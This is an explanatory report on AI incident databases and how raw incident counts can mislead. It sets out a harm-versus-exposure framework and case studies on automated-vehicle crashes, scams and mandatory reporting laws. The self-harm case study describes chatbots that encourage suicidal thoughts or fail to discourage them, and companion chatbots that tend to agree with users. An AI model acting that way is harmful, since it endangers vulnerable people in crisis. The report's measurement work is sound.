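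The tracker's misinformation domain mostly covers inadvertent falsehoods. Deliberate disinformation campaigns belong to the malicious actors domain, where Booth reported strong growth. Incidents in the misinformation domain could therefore fall even as false AI-generated content increases overall.

### Who has used the figures

The tracker's figures have reached humanitarian organisations and people who work on technical standards, as well as TIME. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies reproduced a tracker chart in its *World Disasters Report 2026*, in a chapter on harmful information. The chart follows a passage calling for systematic monitoring of AI-generated content and its effects.

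The chart shows the number of AI incidents in each risk domain from 2016 to 2025. It contains no severity ratings, although its caption describes it as showing how the severity of incidents has changed over time. A reader who relied on the caption could mistake a growing number of scams for evidence that AI incidents were becoming more serious.

Thompson presented the tracker's data in May 2026 in a keynote at a workshop on AI incident management hosted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST said the workshop's outcomes would inform future guidelines. Thompson's slide, titled "Related incidents are growing rapidly", included a note that most incidents of harm from AI go unreported. He suggested gaps that NIST could help close, including the need for better data "to understand and predict incident trends".

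## Why rising incident counts need not mean rising risk

A claim that incidents are growing, like the one on Thompson's slide for the NIST workshop, mixes three quantities: how readily people notice and report harms, exposure (the opportunity for harm, such as the number of chatbot conversations), and harm per unit of exposure. The third is closest to what most people mean when they ask whether AI is becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count can't separate the three.

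An imaginary chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 medical conversations. It has 100 million such conversations in a year, so it causes 10,000 harms. One in 1,000 of these reaches a database, which gives 10 records. The next year, use doubles and the developer halves the error rate, so there are again 10,000 harms. But journalists have become interested in the subject, and three in 1,000 harms now reach the database. The count has tripled to 30, although the number of harms is the same and each conversation is half as risky.

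### How an event reaches a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and its entry in a public database:

1. Detection: someone can see that harm has occurred.
2. Attribution: someone recognises it as an AI failure.
3. Recording: someone makes a record, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
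6. Scope: the event fits the database's definition of an incident.

A fatal robotaxi crash easily passes all six, because the damage is visible, the car is clearly automated, a regulator investigates and newspapers cover the story. Harms also tend to pass if they are sudden, novel and easy to blame on AI, and if the victim speaks English and has the resources to complain.

A credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country might penalise people from certain postcodes. Each applicant knows only that the lender refused them. Nobody compares the refusals, the lender has no reason to publish them, and no single applicant can afford to sue. In Mengesha and colleagues' version of this example, the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. Bias cases that reach court, harms that academic surveys uncover, and terrorism-related incidents that governments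 keep quiet fall between this example and widely reported incidents.

If each of the six filters let through half of the harms that reached it, only one in 64 would enter the database. The trend would still be accurate if that share stayed constant, because the count would double when harms doubled. But the count can mislead when the filters change from year to year or differ between kinds of harm.

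### The Kosovo cluster

One editor's attention can raise the AIID's incident count. Of the 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026, 15 concerned Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton, the editor, had noticed reports of AI-generated media around the country's election, then looked more closely at local coverage and worked backwards in time to collect incidents that had received little or no attention abroad.

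Atherton warned readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harms occur in a particular country. The same caution applies to the batch's concentrations of autonomous-vehicle incidents and older chatbot cases, which partly reflect what the editors researched in those months.

The search greatly increased the count in one category. In Atherton's roundup, 14 of the 25 new incidents under political and civic influence operations came from Kosovo. Six of the 15 Kosovo incidents are dated 2025, so the search also raised the count for a year that had already ended.

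Atherton's search improved the record by preserving local reporting that would otherwise be hard to find. But it also made coverage less even across countries, because nobody did a similar search for most of the others.

The supply of reports is similarly concentrated. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote in 2026, the AIID had received 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 (84%) came from 123 named contributors. An unknown number of anonymous people sent the other 934. Most contributors whom the team could ask about their methods submit articles they happen to come across, though some set up keyword alerts or use translation tools to search foreign coverage. A submission is usually one article, so these figures are not counts of incidents. Still, if a few prolific contributors took up a new subject or lost interest, the annual incident count could rise or fall even if the number of actual incidents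 stayed the same.

### Why the OECD's total is ten times larger

Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID and 14,530 entries in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Part of the gap arises because the OECD total includes 5,312 hazards, defined as events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Without them, the OECD monitor still has 9,218 incidents, more than six times the AIID's number.

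Most of the remaining gap probably comes from how the two projects collect reports. At the AIID, human editors group articles about the same event. The OECD monitor takes clusters of articles from a news intelligence platform and uses language models to classify them. It works in a rolling four-day window, so articles about one event that appear further apart may become separate entries. A death, the family's lawsuit months later and a court hearing the following year could count as three incidents. The monitor also includes stories about a general pattern or a potential weakness.

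Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for US cases of chatbots and self-harm and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed composite narratives and duplicates, three individual cases remained. The AIID had 12 matches for the same year, six of which were individual cases. The searches used different filters, so the comparison is rough, but the larger database did not contain more usable cases.

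Neither total is an estimate of how many harms have occurred. Mengesha and colleagues think underreporting is so severe that even a database with duplicates probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. The two projects also probably rely on many of the same news stories, so a rise in both is only slightly stronger evidence than a rise in one.

### Estimating harm and exposure separately

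The framework that Mengesha and colleagues propose starts with a monitoring question that specifies a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event to count and a timeframe. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for two periods and compares how fast each has grown. Mengesha's co-authors include Mylius, Slattery and Sean McGregor of the Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs the AIID.

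The team's clearest example is crashes of highly automated vehicles on US roads, which manufacturers and operators must report to the federal road safety regulator. Recorded crashes nearly doubled, from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. But the team estimated that the miles these vehicles drove more than tripled, from about 57 million to 187 million, so crashes fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

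The direction of the two trends places each question in one of four trajectories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

Vehicle crashes are "mitigating" because people drive more but each mile causes less harm. A risk is "concentrating" when fewer people face it but those who do fare worse, which may call for targeted protection. When the evidence cannot establish both trends, the question is "unclassifiable".

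The quality of the evidence determines how confident the analyst can be. The best evidence is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as the crash reports. An estimate pieced together from partial sources is weaker, and expert judgement is weaker still. If the experts can't agree, or if their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst abstains.

### Chatbots and self-harm

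The main case study covers conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A conversation counts as harmful if the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them, even if no injury results. The study therefore measures something much broader than deaths like the one in Montreal.

Nobody publishes the number of such conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated it. They used reported figures for ChatGPT's weekly users, the share of those users in the United States (about 18%) and ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots to estimate that US weekly users of all chatbots rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that around 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that rate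 to every chatbot and estimated about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

The team estimated harm using OpenAI's evaluations of how its models respond in difficult conversations about suicide. They put the share of undesired responses at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. This gave estimates of 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harm grew by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled, so the share of relevant conversations that were harmful fell from 60% to about 33%.

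The whole improvement comes from OpenAI's figures for models it released from August 2025. Mengesha and colleagues applied those figures to Google's Gemini, which had published no comparable data, and to companion platforms such as Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users. That matters because most of the widely reported suicides involve teenagers. But even if the other chatbots had stayed at 60%, the overall share would still have fallen to roughly 43%, assuming ChatGPT accounted for a little under two-thirds of conversations.

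The absolute numbers are less certain. OpenAI ran its evaluations on challenging conversations, so a 60% failure rate may be too high for ordinary ones. The 0.15% figure dates from October 2025, and the team assumed it also held in early 2024. If people in crisis have become more or less likely to turn to chatbots, exposure did not change in proportion to the number of users.

To express this uncertainty, the team treated each harm estimate as accurate to within a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate to within a factor of 1.5, then drew values at random many times. The result was 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating. Harm per conversation fell in about 82% of draws, calculated from the published inputs. The mitigating share is lower because the method is designed to move weight to "unclassifiable" when the draws disagree about the direction of a trend.

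The simulation also draws harm and exposure independently, although the team calculated one from the other. An error in the number of users would change both and leave their ratio unchanged, so in this respect the simulation may overstate the uncertainty. But the factors of 2 and 1.5 are rough judgements and may be too narrow if OpenAI's figures don't hold for other companies.

A problem labelled "mitigating" can still be growing. On these estimates, there were 1.6 million more harmful conversations in 2025 than in 2024. Someone planning crisis services might care more about that increase than about the falling rate.

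### How two reports inflated the count

Mengesha and colleagues also searched the AIID for incidents that matched the question. A language model estimated how many instances of harm each record described, and a script added up the estimates. The total was 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

Two composite records account for almost all of that increase. One covered OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The other covered an assessment of several platforms' chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harms including suicide. Each is a single record, but the model assigned it a number based on the whole population it described. The other 2025 matches were six individual cases, three safety tests and a warning from the American Psychological Association.

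The size of the change from 2024 to 2025 therefore depends heavily on what one counts:

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID incidents | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Individual cases among them | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| Instances of harm estimated from them | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | At least 5,000 times |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
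| Estimated harmful share of relevant conversations | 60% | 33% | 0.6 times |

The team describes the database figures as unrepresentative but says they point in the same direction as its own estimate of total harm. This is weak support for the estimate, because the script's rules call for abstaining when either period has fewer than three full matches, and 2024 had two. The record of OpenAI's statement may also be based on the announcement that supplied the 0.15% figure, in which case it is not separate evidence.

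The tracker counts incidents rather than estimated instances of harm, so a composite record, which covers several instances, adds only one to its totals. It can still affect the severity ratings.

### Why scams and cyberattacks defeat the method

Fraud accounts for much of the growth in the tracker's data, but Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in deepfake investment scams. Investment fraud complaints to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but the FBI published no such count for earlier years. Older surveys also suggest that only about 5% of mass-market fraud victims report the crime to a government body or a consumer bureau.

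Exposure is an even bigger problem, because it should include every attempt, even those that failed. A driverless car's mileage is recorded whether or not it crashes, but scammers don't publish how many people they approached, and few people report a fake advertisement they scrolled past. Without the number of attempts, we can't tell from complaints whether scams are becoming more effective. An increase from 1,000 victims one year to 1,500 the next would mean that scams became more effective if attempts rose from 100,000 to 120,000, but less effective if attempts rose to 300,000.

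The analyst could instead divide by the number of American adults online, which has stayed at around 249 million. Investment fraud complaints per person would then have risen by about half. But this measure can't show whether scams have become more convincing or just more numerous. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that attempts have risen faster than losses, which would make the trend mitigating, but they consider the evidence too weak to say so.

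The team had the same difficulty with AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies, where it was unclear even whether harm was rising or falling. In Verizon's annual breach data, confirmed breaches at large financial organisations fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The team thought the fall was probably noise, because the data did not give the victim's size for most breaches. Companies also tend to handle failed attacks internally, so the records contain mostly successful ones.

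### What mandatory reporting would add

Laws that require companies to report incidents could reveal harms that no journalist hears about. The broadest is the EU AI Act, whose Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died.

It is unclear how far this duty already applies. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, including the rules that define which systems are high-risk, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. But according to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, incident reporting has applied to some systems covered by product safety law since 2 August 2026. The National Law Review noted that the delay did not include a separate reporting duty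 for the largest general-purpose models.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and an Illinois law follows in 2027. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers of frontier models (those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations) to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Such incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some risks of harm to more than 50 people. The Ontario fraud would fall outside that definition, and the Montreal suicide probably would too.

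In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that a threshold based on computing power misses risks from AI agents, because those risks depend more on the agents' autonomy and tools. They add that developers often can't observe what happens to models that anyone can download, and that the law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

Much of the new information may also never become public. New York exempts the reports from its public records law, California does not require their publication, and the EU has no mandate to combine or publish the reports its authorities receive. The AIID, and therefore the tracker, would usually learn of these incidents only if a company, an official or a journalist made them public. Even a complete set of reports would cover only the harms. To calculate risk, regulators would also need figures on use, like those OpenAI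 chose to publish about conversations involving suicide.
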